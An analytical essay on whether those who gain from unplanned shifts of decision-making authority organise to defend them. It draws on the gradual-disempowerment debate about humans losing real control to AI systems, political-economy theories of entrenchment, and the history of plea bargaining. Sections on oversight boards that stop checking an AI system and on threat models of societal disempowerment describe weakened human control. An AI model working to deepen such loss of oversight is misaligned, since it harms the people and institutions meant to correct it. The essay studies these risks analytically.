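# When authority shifts without a plan: do those who gain from the shift come to defend it?

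## The objection, and what would count as evidence for it

In government, business and law, the people who formally hold the power to decide do not always make the decisions. Sometimes a rival has deliberately taken that power from them. Often, though, they handed it over one decision at a time because that was easier, and after some years they still sign the papers while somebody else, or a piece of software, makes the choices. The *cui bono* objection (Latin for "to whose benefit?") holds that whoever gains from such a shift has a reason to resist its reversal and will act on that reason, even if nobody planned the shift. It challenges the view that an unplanned shift is less worrying than a coup because, without a plotter, nobody seems to stand in the way of undoing it.

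### A board that stops reading

In a hypothetical hospital group, an oversight board of five doctors must approve every request for an expensive treatment. The group buys an AI system that processes each patient's file and recommends approval or refusal. For two months the doctors still read every file themselves. They disagree with the system in four of 300 cases, and after a second look they accept its recommendation in three of those. By summer they read a file only when the system recommends refusal. A year later the chair puts the whole list of requests to a single vote, and the meeting ends after twenty minutes.

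This is an *agentless drain*, meaning that real decision-making power has moved away from its formal holder without any person or group planning the move as a shift of power. The hospital meant to buy software and the vendor meant to sell it, but neither meant to end the doctors' say over treatment. The board is the *delegator*, the body that formally holds the authority and has let others exercise it. The *recipient* is whoever exercises the authority in practice afterwards, here the AI system and, behind it, the company that sets its thresholds. A *beneficiary* is anyone better off because of the shift. Here the beneficiaries include the vendor, the finance office, which now gets its answers in a day, and the doctors, who have their Thursday evenings back. Delegators often benefit from their own loss of power, which is easy to overlook when one looks only for an outsider who profited.

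Suppose a new chair proposes that the doctors go back to reading the files. The cui bono objection is a claim about what would happen next.

### Kulveit and colleagues, and Davidson's reply

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something like the hospital board's story could happen to whole societies. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because they depend on people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers cannot neglect them entirely. If AI systems do the work better or more cheaply, the state no longer needs them. Each firm or ministry replaces people for its own reasons, and those that hold out lose ground to those that don't. Humanity could end up with no real influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by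 humans or machines. Formal institutions might well survive. Kulveit and colleagues say that oversight boards, for example, could stay in place but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same outcome, in which people keep their votes and formal authority but lose actual power, without anyone needing to act out of malice.

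The best-known argument that authority can drain away without anyone planning it does, though, contain a version of the cui bono objection. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that replace people with AI to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and so become wealthier still. Their precedent is the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture, and they note in passing that AI developers already have a motive to oppose some regulation. They also warn that limits on AI will often mean giving up something valuable, and that the more people have to give up, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits.

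Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the account thin because every feedback loop in it pushes towards disempowerment and hardly anyone organises against the trend. He instead imagines two blocs. The first is "AI-loyalists", the entrepreneurs, employees, suppliers and others who defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it. The second is people who have lost jobs or autonomy. The idea is plausible, but the loyalist bloc is a conjecture. The revolts Jedlička cites, such as the Luddites' attacks on power looms in 1811 and 1812, were by people who had lost from new machines, so they are poor evidence of what those who gain will do.

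A more basic disagreement is about who holds power at the end. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, finds its most convincing versions either depend on misalignment, meaning AI systems whose goals depart from those of the people they serve, or end with power concentrated in a few human hands. He argues that wages may vanish, but somebody owns the capital, AI systems can invest it for the owners, and governments can tax what the machines earn. Most people could still lose badly, but the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies would see their own loss of power coming if they had truthful AI advisers, and they are few enough to strike a bargain that prevents it. Davidson accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which everybody loses power although the AI is aligned, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than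 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also grants that power could become concentrated without an elite trying to seize it, simply because its members let markets and competition run.

In the comments below Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that formal power can stop translating into real power. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but early monarchs had a large say over that money and today's has practically none. Another commenter objected that the kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed in the struggle over it. This is a good objection. Parliament deliberately fought to take power from the crown, so the monarchy is a weak precedent for a loss of power that nobody planned.

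The cui bono objection does not depend on whether Davidson or Kulveit is right. On Davidson's view, a definite group of humans has gained by the end, while on Kulveit's there may be no human winners by then, but many people gain along the way and would oppose a reversal while one is still possible. The objection does threaten Davidson's claim that work on gradual disempowerment can largely wait. He argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, whereas in AI takeovers and coups, powerful actors push hard for the outcome and resistance may fail. If beneficiaries organise, this difference shrinks, because powerful people would push for gradual disempowerment too, but only later, once they had something to keep.

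The other side's argument also has a gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that an argument for it must also explain why the available means of correction fail. Resistance by those who benefit is one possible explanation, but it needs its own evidence.

### Who did it, and who will defend it

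Asking who benefits can serve two quite different kinds of inference. A detective asks who benefits from a death to find the killer, reasoning backwards from a gain to the cause of the event. A minister who wants to abolish a subsidy asks who benefits from it to predict who will protest, which means reasoning forwards from a gain to somebody's later conduct.

The backward inference has a well-known weakness, which the social theorist Jon Elster has spent much of his career examining. He criticises functional explanation, which accounts for a pattern of behaviour by its consequences, usually by the good it does for someone. He rejects, for example, the idea that blood feuds exist because they keep populations at a sustainable size. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) argues that because causes come before their effects, a consequence can help to explain a behaviour only if it feeds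 back to cause later instances of that behaviour. A baby first cries because something hurts. The crying brings its parents, and the baby then cries more often than it otherwise would have. The attention explains the later crying but not the first cry. Elster concludes that the benefits of a pattern explain it only if someone can show the specific feedback mechanism, and that even then its first occurrence "must be due to something else", so a single event cannot have a functional explanation.

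In biology, natural selection provides the loop. Social scientists usually can't point to anything comparable. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, calls this the empty black box problem.

In the hospital case, the vendor earns more now that the board approves everything, but this doesn't show that the vendor engineered the change. The higher earnings came after the doctors stopped reading, so they cannot have made them stop. If a sales manager urged the chair to trust the list, that would be a real causal link, and an email or a witness could prove it. It would also mean that the drain was not agentless. Without such a link, the profit only gives an investigator somewhere to look. Elster groups functional explanation with conspiracy theories because both come from a wish to find more meaning in events than the facts support.

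One reply to Elster is that societies do have something like natural selection. The blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), which summarises one of his earlier essays, suggests that practices may compete and spread much as genes do. This has some force here because Kulveit and colleagues rely on such a process when they expect organisations that keep humans in charge to lose out. Hospitals with rubber-stamping boards might run more cheaply and expand, and other hospitals might copy them. That would be a real mechanism explaining why the practice spread, but it would not mean that those who benefit from the practice brought it about.

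The same essay helps show why the forward inference can hold when the backward one fails. Elster's weak claim is that an institution often benefits some dominant group in ways that nobody intended and that the group does not trace to the institution. Hardly anyone would deny this. He attacks the stronger claim that these unnoticed benefits explain why the institution exists. At the start, an agentless drain may fit the weak claim exactly. Once the beneficiaries work out where their gain comes from, they can act deliberately to keep it. Explaining what they do then requires no functional reasoning, because their intention exists before the action it causes. So although the vendor's profit cannot explain the first unread file, it can explain the vendor's letter to the hospital's director two years later opposing the new chair's proposal.

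Those who gain from the shift can also defend it better by acting intentionally than a blind process could. Elster observes that people, unlike natural selection, can accept a loss now for a larger gain later and can wait for the right moment. For example, a vendor that fears losing its contract can cut its price for a year to keep it.

### From gain to entrenchment

That the forward inference *can* hold does not mean that it does. Four things have to happen:

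1. Someone gains from the shift.
2. They notice the gain and know where it comes from.
3. They organise to protect it.
4. Their resistance works.

People often assert that someone gains from a shift and assume the rest. Gains are easy to find, since almost any lasting arrangement suits somebody, but they may be too small or too scattered to matter politically. The hospital's patients get their answers a few days sooner, and few of them will ever know why. Even those who gain a lot may not realize that the shift helped them. The finance office, for example, may credit its own new scheduling for the speed. Beneficiaries who know they share a stake in the arrangement and act on it form a *constituency*.

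Acting on a stake takes time and money, and there are well-developed theories of which groups manage it. Those that do mount an *organised defence*, which here means spending, lobbying, litigation, refusal or delay intended to prevent a reversal. Private complaints and a vendor's ordinary marketing do not count. Even organised groups often lose. Strictly, the cui bono objection is only that beneficiaries will resist, so a case in which they fought and lost would be evidence for it. But such a case would offer little support for the conclusion that unplanned shifts are as hard to undo as planned ones.

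Someone can find every link in the chain likely and still be wrong to expect entrenchment in a given case. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four steps has a four in five chance of happening, given the ones before it. The whole sequence then happens about 41 per cent of the time.

Any drain that lasts also has a rival explanation, which is that reversal would be difficult even if nobody opposed it. After three years the hospital's doctors have lost practice, the board's secretary has moved to another job, and the computer system no longer produces files that a person can read in ten minutes. These difficulties are the *switching cost*. Jedlička makes a similar point about technology in general: arrangements often become hard to undo because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate, and less often because they are technically superior. *Interest-driven entrenchment*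 is persistence caused by organised defence rather than by switching cost. From a distance the two look identical, because in both the board goes on approving lists.

To tell the two explanations apart, we need facts that only one of them would lead us to expect, which is also Elster's general advice for choosing between explanations that fit the same observation. If switching cost is the explanation, we should find budgets, retraining plans and missed deadlines, and the arrangement should give way once somebody pays for the change. If organised defence is the explanation, we should find lawsuits, lobbying or refusals by people who stand to lose, and these should continue when a workable replacement is ready. Real cases will be harder to classify. A vendor can raise the switching cost on purpose, for instance by refusing to hand over data, and people with something to lose will naturally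 talk about the cost of change, which may be real.

### Five questions for every case

The evidence comes from seven sets of cases, and the same five questions apply to each.

1. **Was the shift unplanned?** One should establish a fact before explaining it. If somebody set out to take the authority, the case is an ordinary power grab and has little bearing on agentless drains.
2. **Who gained?** The answer has to include the delegator where the delegator gained too.
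3. **Who defended it?** Court filings, lobbying records, testimony and documented refusals count as evidence here. A motive alone does not, because to infer the defence from the gain would assume the very thing in dispute.
4. **Who had the power to revoke?** This means the legal and practical ability to take the authority back, and whose consent that requires. The hospital board could end its drain with one vote. A legislature may need both chambers and a president's signature.
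5. **What happened when someone tried to reverse it?** If nobody tried, the arrangement's survival is weak evidence either way, since resistance to a reversal is hard to observe where there was no reversal to resist.

Evidence for the objection would come from cases where the shift was unplanned, the beneficiaries fought its reversal, and their resistance affected the outcome in a way that switching cost cannot explain. Cases where the beneficiaries had a large and obvious stake in the authority and the means to keep it, but did not defend it, would count against the objection.

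The cases range from jury trials to the military use of AI. Some shifts lasted and others were reversed. Some recipients did not resist, and one offered part of its authority back. These cases matter most for a fair test, because a collection of only famous fights would make resistance look universal. They are also the hardest to explain. Elster warns that a non-event, such as a protest that never took place, rarely has an explanation of its own, and that it is usually better to explain the people who did act and treat the silence of the others as what remains. Recipients who kept quiet should therefore be compared with recipients in a similar position who resisted.

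The seven sets of cases were picked for contrast, so they can show which circumstances go together with resistance and which with its absence, but not how often beneficiaries resist in general. In every case, somebody also eventually noticed that the authority had moved, which is a bias that no choice of cases could remove.

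## How gains turn into organised defence, and when they do not

If the hospital's new chair proposes that the doctors read the files again, the vendor will probably object and the patients probably will not, even though the patients together may have far more at stake. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why only some of the people who gain from an arrangement defend it, and these explanations do not always imply that the same people will defend it.

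### Five vendors and ten million citizens

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a shared interest do not naturally band together to pursue it. If a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who gave nothing. Each member therefore does best by letting the others contribute, and if they all reason this way, nobody contributes. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, this argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name overstates his argument, because Olson allowed for exceptions. In a small group, one member's share of the gain can be large enough to justify acting alone. A large group needs either compulsion or a *selective incentive*, a reward that goes only to those who contribute.

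A rough condition puts this into numbers. It is a simplification for comparing the cases, and Olson did not propose it in this form. A beneficiary defends an arrangement when

(G/n) × Δp > c

Here G is the total gain from the arrangement, n is the number of people or firms sharing it, Δp is how much one member's effort raises the chance of keeping the arrangement, and c is what that member gives up to make the effort.

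Suppose that software from five vendors has taken over a public agency's decisions, and that each vendor gains $10 million from this, or $50 million in total. A campaign against reversal costs a vendor $200,000 and raises the arrangement's chance of survival by five percentage points. That increase is worth $500,000 to the vendor, so the campaign pays. Suppose also that ten million citizens would gain $200 million in total, or $20 each, if officials took the decisions back. A citizen's letter might improve the odds of that by one in a million, which makes it worth two thousandths of a cent to the citizen. On this arithmetic no citizen writes, even though the citizens together have four times as much at stake as the vendors.

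Vendors can also leave the work to each other. Once two of them have paid for campaigns, a third campaign might add only one percentage point. That would be worth $100,000 to the vendor paying for it, but the campaign would cost $200,000. Small groups do act, but they usually do less than would be best for the group as a whole.

The condition assumes that members share the gain equally and act only out of self-interest. In practice, one member may have most of the gain and defend it alone, and people also write letters out of anger or principle. Some beneficiaries don't need a campaign. The hospital's five doctors sit on the board that would have to approve the change, so they can vote no. When the delegator gains from its own loss of authority, c can be close to zero.

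### Gains that help to pay for their own defence

Olson takes groups as given. Political scientists who study *policy feedback*, the effect of an existing arrangement on the later politics that decide whether it survives, add that the arrangement can change the groups. Pierson's review of this research, *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), distinguishes the incentives a policy creates from the resources it hands out.

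The incentive to organise is often money that people want to protect. After the American Civil War, Congress made pensions for Union veterans more generous, and the veterans then organised to demand further improvements. Resources can also help groups organise, because they can solve the free-rider problem. In Sweden and some other countries, governments let trade unions run the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a private reason to join a union. Membership in those countries rose quickly and settled at a higher level than elsewhere. In the United States, many older people paid subscriptions to the AARP, now a formidable pensioners' lobby, because they wanted the health insurance it sold to members.

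Governments can also come to depend on a group for information and skilled staff, and Pierson notes that this helps the group get its way. This matters a great deal for agentless drains, because a recipient gains expertise just by doing the work. After three years, the vendor may be the only party that can explain why the hospital's system refuses a treatment. A director considering replacing the system will then have to ask the vendor what would happen. In the condition, Δp has risen although the vendor has spent nothing on politics.

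How often such effects occur is another matter. Pierson called the evidence illustrative and said plainly that nobody yet knew how common they were.

### People who paid to get in

Asking who gained from a shift can miss some of its fiercest defenders. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, tried to explain why many government programmes meant to help an industry seem to leave the people in it no better off. He argued that the first people in the industry took the whole gain at the start, and those who came later had to buy their way in.

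The standard illustration is the taxi permit, or medallion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city limits the number of taxis, so that each permit brings in $10,000 a year more than the owner could earn otherwise. If investors expect a five per cent return, the permit will sell for $200,000. A driver who received one free in the first year and sells it gains $200,000. The buyer pays $200,000 for an extra $10,000 a year, which is only the normal return. If the city then lifts the limit, the buyer loses $200,000, and so has a strong reason to defend the limit despite never having profited from it. The Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*, a commentary on Tullock's example, concludes that there is no fair way out.

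Authority that shifts without a plan can also have a price, even when nobody may legally sell it. An investor who buys the hospital's vendor pays for the contracts the vendor is likely to keep. The investor is therefore worse off if the shift is reversed, despite having gained nothing when the doctors stopped reading.

In *Policy Persistence* (a 1995 working paper, published in a journal in 1999), Coate and Morris start from an objection to the usual explanation of why policies persist. If farmers are well enough organised to keep a subsidy, they should have been well enough organised to win it in the first place. The subsidy would then exist now whether or not an earlier government had introduced it, so its history would not explain why it exists. The same objection challenges the fear that an unplanned shift in authority will entrench itself. The recipients did not campaign to gain the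 authority, so it is unclear why they should be able to campaign to keep it.

Coate and Morris argue that people invest in order to benefit from a policy, and that the investment makes the policy worth more to them. Their model has one firm, two sectors and two periods. Suppose, using invented figures that satisfy the model's assumptions, that the firm earns 10 per period in sector A. In sector B it earns 13 if a government policy favours the sector and 6 if not. Each move between sectors costs 2, and the policy costs the citizens 8. A politician who cares equally about society's total wealth and his own income will adopt the policy if the firm pays him more than society loses.

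A firm still in sector A would earn 13 under the policy, less a moving cost of 2, which is a gain of 1 over the 10 it earns now. Society's total wealth, including the firm's profit, would fall from 10 to 3. The firm would have to pay at least 7 for a policy worth 1 to it, so it doesn't. If the policy was already in force in the first period and the firm moved to sector B, the firm will earn 13 if the policy stays but only 8 if it lapses, after paying 2 to move back. The policy is then worth 5 to the firm. Society's loss from keeping it has shrunk to 3, because the first move is already paid for and ending the policy would require a second, so the firm pays and the policy survives.

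The firm's willingness to pay has risen by 4. This is twice the cost of moving, as it would be with any figures that fit the assumptions. If moving were free, the policy would be worth 3 to the firm in either sector and would cost society 5, so the politician would drop it whatever had happened before.

Coate and Morris take the first period's policy as given when they show that a policy can persist, so their result does not depend on whether anybody planned it. It does depend on citizens staying out of the contest over the policy. Coate and Morris follow Olson in assuming that each citizen loses too little to take part, and they acknowledge that if citizens were organised, a policy that reduced total wealth would not survive in their model.

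### Experts who need the tool to stay in use

Some defenders have neither received the authority nor bought anything. Béland and Howlett (2016), in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, develop the idea of an *instrument constituency*, a network of people who build, run and promote a particular policy tool. It can include academics, consultants, civil servants and firms. The term comes from Jan-Peter Voss and Arno Simons, who studied how carbon and emissions trading spread in Europe. Members of the network are loyal to the tool and will recommend it for one problem after another, which explains why governments often seem to have a solution before they have settled on the problem.

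The people with a stake in the hospital's system might include the consultants who installed it, the manager whose department maintains it and a university group that publishes papers about its thresholds. If the system was originally introduced because of a shortage of doctors and the shortage ends, these people may well find another reason to keep it. But they do not need the system to make the final decisions, so they might not resist a reform that returned every decision to the doctors and kept the software for advice.

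There is still little evidence for instrument constituencies. Béland and Howlett add two social policy cases, social insurance and pension reform, but say these are meant to illustrate the idea rather than establish strict causes.

### Two obstacles that look the same

A second rough condition, again a simplification for comparing the cases, covers the last step, from resistance to entrenchment. Reversal happens when

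V > S + D

V is what the reversal is worth to whoever holds the power to revoke, S is the switching cost, and D is the cost that defenders impose. D can be much larger than what the defenders spend. For example, five vendors might spend a total of $1 million on lawyers and delay a new system for two years, costing the agency $100 million. V can be much smaller than the public's interest, because the citizens' $200 million counts only to the extent that officials feel it.

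Officials at two hypothetical agencies give the full $200 million its due weight. At the first, reversal would cost $220 million in new staff and rebuilt systems, and nobody would object. At the second, switching would cost only $20 million, but the vendors' lawsuits and delays would add $200 million. The total is $220 million at each agency, so neither reverses, and officials at both correctly say that a change would be too expensive.

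When switching to an alternative is expensive enough, nobody may need to work to block a reversal. Pierson's example is American public pensions, where workers' payroll taxes pay the pensions of people who have already retired. A move to private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' pensions and for its own. He says this is part of why the Reagan administration could not restructure public pensions. In Britain, where the comparable state scheme had not yet matured, the double payment was much smaller, and the Thatcher government made a major shift to private pensions. Pierson observes that this sort of lock-in tends to prevent conflict, because nobody seriously proposes the alternative.

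Beneficiaries who stay silent in public may still be organised to defend their gains. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, point out that stopping a change is usually less visible than making one, and harder to trace to anyone in particular. A phone call to a committee chair may be enough to stop a change.

A cheap substitute would show the difference between the two agencies. If a new product cut the switching cost to $60 million at the first agency and $5 million at the second, the first would reverse, since $200 million is more than $60 million. The second would still face obstacles of $205 million and would not reverse.

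In this test, a fight that continues after a substitute arrives is much better evidence than a quick reversal. A quick reversal does not prove that nobody was defending the old arrangement, because the substitute may also have weakened the motive to defend it. Coate and Morris's model implies that S and D are connected, since a firm with a lot of sunk investment has more to defend. If the old vendors can sell the substitute, their stake in the old system falls along with the switching cost, and they may stop fighting just as the change becomes affordable.

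### Losers organise too

So far the theories mostly support the cui bono objection. Galvin and Hacker give the best reason to doubt that the beneficiaries will go unopposed. They study *policy drift*, in which a law stays the same but its effects change because the world around it does, as when a minimum wage isn't raised with inflation. Drift differs from an agentless drain because it shifts a rule's outcome rather than the power to decide, and because the winners often block an update on purpose. But the two are closely related, since in both the formal arrangement stays in place while its substance changes slowly and with little notice.

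Galvin and Hacker argue that some of the deepest political effects of drift come from how the losers respond, whereas most earlier research had looked at the winners. The groups that grew up around the old policy must adapt or disappear, and new groups form to represent people whom the drift has hurt. Since they cannot get the law itself changed, both kinds of group try to work around it through the courts, the states or a new programme alongside the old one. Galvin and Hacker trace this pattern in four areas of American policy.

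In US labour law, the side that lost power organised, but employers still prevailed. Congress passed the Wagner Act, which governs relations between unions and private employers, in 1935 and last revised it in 1959. Union membership in the private sector fell from about a third of workers in the 1940s to 6.4 per cent in 2018. Bills to update the law had majorities in both chambers in 1992 and 1994, but opponents blocked them with a filibuster, the Senate procedure that lets a minority prevent a vote. Unions and new kinds of workers' group turned to the states, which passed many employment laws, but these efforts did little to change employers' power or their reasons to resist.

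In health care, by contrast, some of those who had gained from a stalemate helped to end it. Between 1965 and 2010, attempts at a major expansion of public coverage repeatedly failed, which benefited insurers, drug makers and hospitals. By the 2000s they were benefiting less, because small employers had stopped offering insurance, large ones paid their workers' claims directly, and hospitals had more patients who couldn't pay. New groups were also campaigning for government insurance for everyone, which threatened to put private insurers out of business. Parts of the industry decided to help write a moderate reform rather than risk a radical one, and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. They did so because their gains had shrunk and become riskier to defend, not because they had become more public-spirited.

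The third area is welfare, where drift led to expansion. Congress created a small programme of cash aid for single mothers in 1935, and the number of families receiving it quintupled between 1962 and 1995. Democrats in the House of Representatives protected the programme for decades. Conservative family groups, which had felt left out of the debate, organised against it, and 43 states got federal permission to try alternatives. After the Republicans won both chambers in 1994, the programme's defenders could no longer block a change, and Congress replaced the programme in 1996. The beneficiaries had been poorly organised for years, and their main national organisation had gone bankrupt in 1975.

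Disability insurance fits the cui bono objection best. Congress set up the programme in 1956 for a narrow group of workers. Recipients grew from 0.18 per cent of the workforce in 1957 to 4.7 per cent in 2016, partly because the population changed and partly because officials read the rules more generously. As the programme grew, it gained more defenders, including lawyers, advice charities and associations for particular disabilities. Many of these groups existed only because of the programme. The business groups that had opposed it from the start mostly gave up because it cost them too little to justify a campaign, which is consistent with Olson's theory of collective action.

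Galvin and Hacker chose two areas that ended in reform and two that did not, so the even split is not an estimate of how often losers succeed. They also think that even a divided group of winners can often hold a drifting policy in place, because American institutions make it much easier to stop a law than to pass one. The winners' advantage should be smaller wherever a single official or a single vote can take the authority back.

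### Support that wears out or never forms

Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, go further and argue that feedback which works against a policy is probably very common, although most research has looked for the kind that sustains it. In later work they describe three mechanisms through which a policy can undermine itself:

1. It imposes losses that nobody expected on groups that are already organised.
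2. Politicians exploit its costs, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.
3. The range of alternatives widens, so that people who once saw no other option now have one.

The first and third mechanisms are easy to recognise in the American cases. Hospitals with unpaid bills were an organised group with an unexpected loss. The states' welfare experiments gave Congress a model to copy, and Massachusetts did the same for health insurance by requiring residents to obtain cover. The third mechanism also makes switching easier, which connects it to the test of whether an easy substitute exists. Through the second mechanism, a single wrongly refused treatment, with a named and photographed patient, could reduce support for the hospital's system more than years of slightly faster answers could increase it.

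Sometimes those who gain from a reform never organise to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, collect reasons why American reforms have failed to build support. One is that the gains are spread too thinly. In the 1960s the Model Cities programme was supposed to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors let the list grow until 227 congressional districts were eligible, without increasing the total funding, and when the programme came under threat no group cared enough to save it. Gains can also come too late. Workers began paying for Social Security, the federal pension scheme, in 1937 but were not due to receive regular pensions until 1942. Support was so weak that Congress brought the date forward to 1940.

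People may also fail to defend a gain because they do not realise they have gained. In 1988 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged the richest pensioners up to $800 extra, less than the new cover was worth to them. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among the poorest, who had the most to gain but did not know it, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

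These were all public programmes with a date, a sponsor and a recorded vote. An agentless drain has none of these, and its gains usually reach the people closest to it at once, as the doctors' free evenings did. It is therefore less likely to lose support because the gains come late than because they are too small or people don't know about them. Another of Patashnik and Zelizer's reasons applies better to attempts at reversal. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the rules for passing tax bills alone, and lobbyists soon got new loopholes through. But when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had shielded them from competition. A delegator that takes its authority back but leaves the recipient in place, with the same staff and the same access, may end up handing it over again.

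Patashnik and Zelizer also cite research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which found that a federal spending programme had a one per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, about nine in ten programmes survive the decade. So if a shift of authority has lasted ten years, that may not be because anyone defended it.

### What each theory leads one to expect

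Applied to shifts of authority, the theories give expectations that the cases can contradict.

| Theory | What we should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | A few beneficiaries with large individual stakes fight, and scattered ones stay silent | A single recipient with a large stake gives way, or scattered beneficiaries organise without any private reward |
| Pierson | Defenders use money, members, access or expertise that the shift gave them | Recipients have no more influence after years of exercising the authority than before |
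| Tullock | Late entrants who paid for their position resist, even if they earn only ordinary returns | Late entrants accept an uncompensated loss quietly |
| Coate and Morris | Resistance rises with the investment that a reversal would waste | Recipients that invested little fight as hard as those that invested heavily |
| Instrument constituencies (Béland and Howlett) | Experts and administrators defend the tool and find new purposes for it | They drop the tool once its first purpose lapses |
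| Galvin and Hacker | Losers form new groups and look for ways round the block, and some winners may defect | Losers stay passive long after the harm is plain |
| Jacobs and Weaver | Support erodes as losses, blame and alternatives build up | Support holds although all three are present |
| Patashnik and Zelizer | No constituency forms where gains are thin, late or misunderstood | Strong defence appears in spite of such gains |

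Many cases will fit several rows. The most informative would be a firm that holds a great deal of authority and earns well from the business around it, but has built very little that depends on keeping that authority. Olson's argument suggests that a single firm with so much at stake will fight to keep it. Coate and Morris's argument suggests that the firm may not, because authority that was not worth campaigning for beforehand should be worth defending afterwards only if the firm has since invested money that depends on keeping it.

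## Plea bargaining: how juries lost most criminal cases

Under the US Constitution, juries try all crimes except impeachments. Yet 97.7 per cent of the 66,662 federal cases from fiscal year 2025 in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* ended in a guilty plea, and 2.3 per cent went to trial. The Commission counts only sentenced defendants, so these figures exclude acquittals and dismissals. Even in murder cases, about three defendants in four pleaded guilty. In the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, 0.8 per cent of cases went to trial, according to the Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District*.

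Most of these pleas come from *plea bargaining*, in which a defendant admits guilt and gives up a trial in return for lighter treatment. In a charge bargain, the prosecutor drops some charges or replaces a serious one with a lesser one. In a sentence bargain, the defendant gets a promise or a recommendation of a particular sentence. The judge still pronounces the sentence, and any defendant can insist on a jury.

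The heavier the penalty after trial, the more pressure the prosecutor can put on a defendant to plead guilty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a charge carries a fixed ten years and the defendant has an even chance of acquittal. The expected sentence at trial is then five years, so an offer of four years is attractive, even to someone who might well have gone free. If the fixed penalty were four years, the expected sentence would be two years, and the prosecutor would have to offer less than that.

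The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that nobody ever proposed the sweeping change that plea bargaining made to American courts. Juries are also unusual delegators because they never agreed to let anyone else decide; defendants give up their juries one at a time. A jury disbands after a single case, so no permanent body of jurors exists to notice that juries decide fewer cases.

### Prosecutors first, then judges, then defenders

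George Fisher, a Stanford law professor and former prosecutor in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, studied the county's court records to find out how this happened. *Plea Bargaining's Triumph*, his 2000 article that later became a book, draws on some 4,000 cases from 1789 to 1910. In one of the earliest clear bargains, from December 1808, Josiah Stevens faced four counts of selling alcohol illegally. He pleaded no contest, the prosecutor dropped three of the counts, and Stevens paid a fine of $6.67 and $47.12 in costs.

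Early bargains clustered in liquor cases because the legislature had set a fixed fine for almost every liquor offence. The judge had little choice about the penalty, so the prosecutor could control the total fine by choosing how many counts to pursue. For most other crimes, judges could choose from a wide range of sentences, so a prosecutor had nothing definite to offer. Murder was the main exception, because it carried a mandatory death sentence that a prosecutor could spare the defendant by accepting a plea to manslaughter. Fisher finds that legislators had given prosecutors this power without realising it.

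Prosecutors had good reason to plea bargain. They worked part-time and without assistants, and most also had a private practice, so they could use the time they saved on criminal cases for paying clients. A plea also removed the risk of losing at trial. In Middlesex, the criminal caseload rose from 42 in 1839 to 443 in 1849. During that decade, the legislature abolished the office of attorney general, which left the district attorneys with more work. It also cut the salaries of most of them from $1,000 to $700. One calculated that he was earning 88 cents a case.

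Legislators objected when they discovered what prosecutors were doing. In 1852 they required the court's consent before a prosecutor could drop a liquor charge, and Fisher found no charge bargains in the liquor cases of 1853. Prosecutors then turned to leaving cases "on file" by never asking for a sentence after a guilty plea. In 1865 legislators largely stopped this practice in liquor cases, but it survived for other crimes and developed into probation.

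Judges came to accept plea bargaining a generation later. They had disliked sentencing people without hearing the evidence and had not wanted to share the power to sentence. But in the last quarter of the century, railways and streetcars led to many more injury lawsuits, which took far longer to try than the debt cases that had once filled the civil lists. The same judges heard civil and criminal cases. They could not force injured passengers to settle, but they could reward defendants who pleaded guilty with shorter sentences. Between 1880 and 1900, people convicted at trial of breaking and entering were sentenced to an average of 38.5 months, compared with 18.7 months for those who pleaded guilty. By 1900, pleas settled 87 per cent of the county's adjudicated criminal cases.

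Plea bargaining also spared judges from being reversed for errors at trial. Fisher's evidence that judges worried about reversal comes mostly from the 1920s, so it helps more to explain why they kept supporting plea bargaining than why they adopted it.

Defence lawyers were the last to gain an interest in plea bargaining, and at first they probably made pleas less common. Juries had never decided every case. In 1789 and 1790, 73 per cent of adjudicated cases in the county's middle court ended in a plea, although the court heard only 23 cases in those two years. These defendants received sentences no lighter than those of people who lost at trial, so Fisher thinks they pleaded guilty because they had no lawyer and no hope. Pleas became less common as more defendants hired lawyers. The typical defence lawyer did not share the prosecutor's and the judge's interest in getting through cases quickly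 until the twentieth century, when public defenders took over most criminal defence.

Fisher calls the outcome "manifestly the work of those courtroom actors who stood to gain from it", but the actors he describes were solving their own problems, decades apart. The prosecutor of 1808 wanted to finish a liquor case, and the judges of the 1880s wanted time for injury suits. None of them set out to replace the jury. This account fits less well after 1852, when prosecutors knew that the legislature disapproved and defended plea bargaining by looking for a way round its law.

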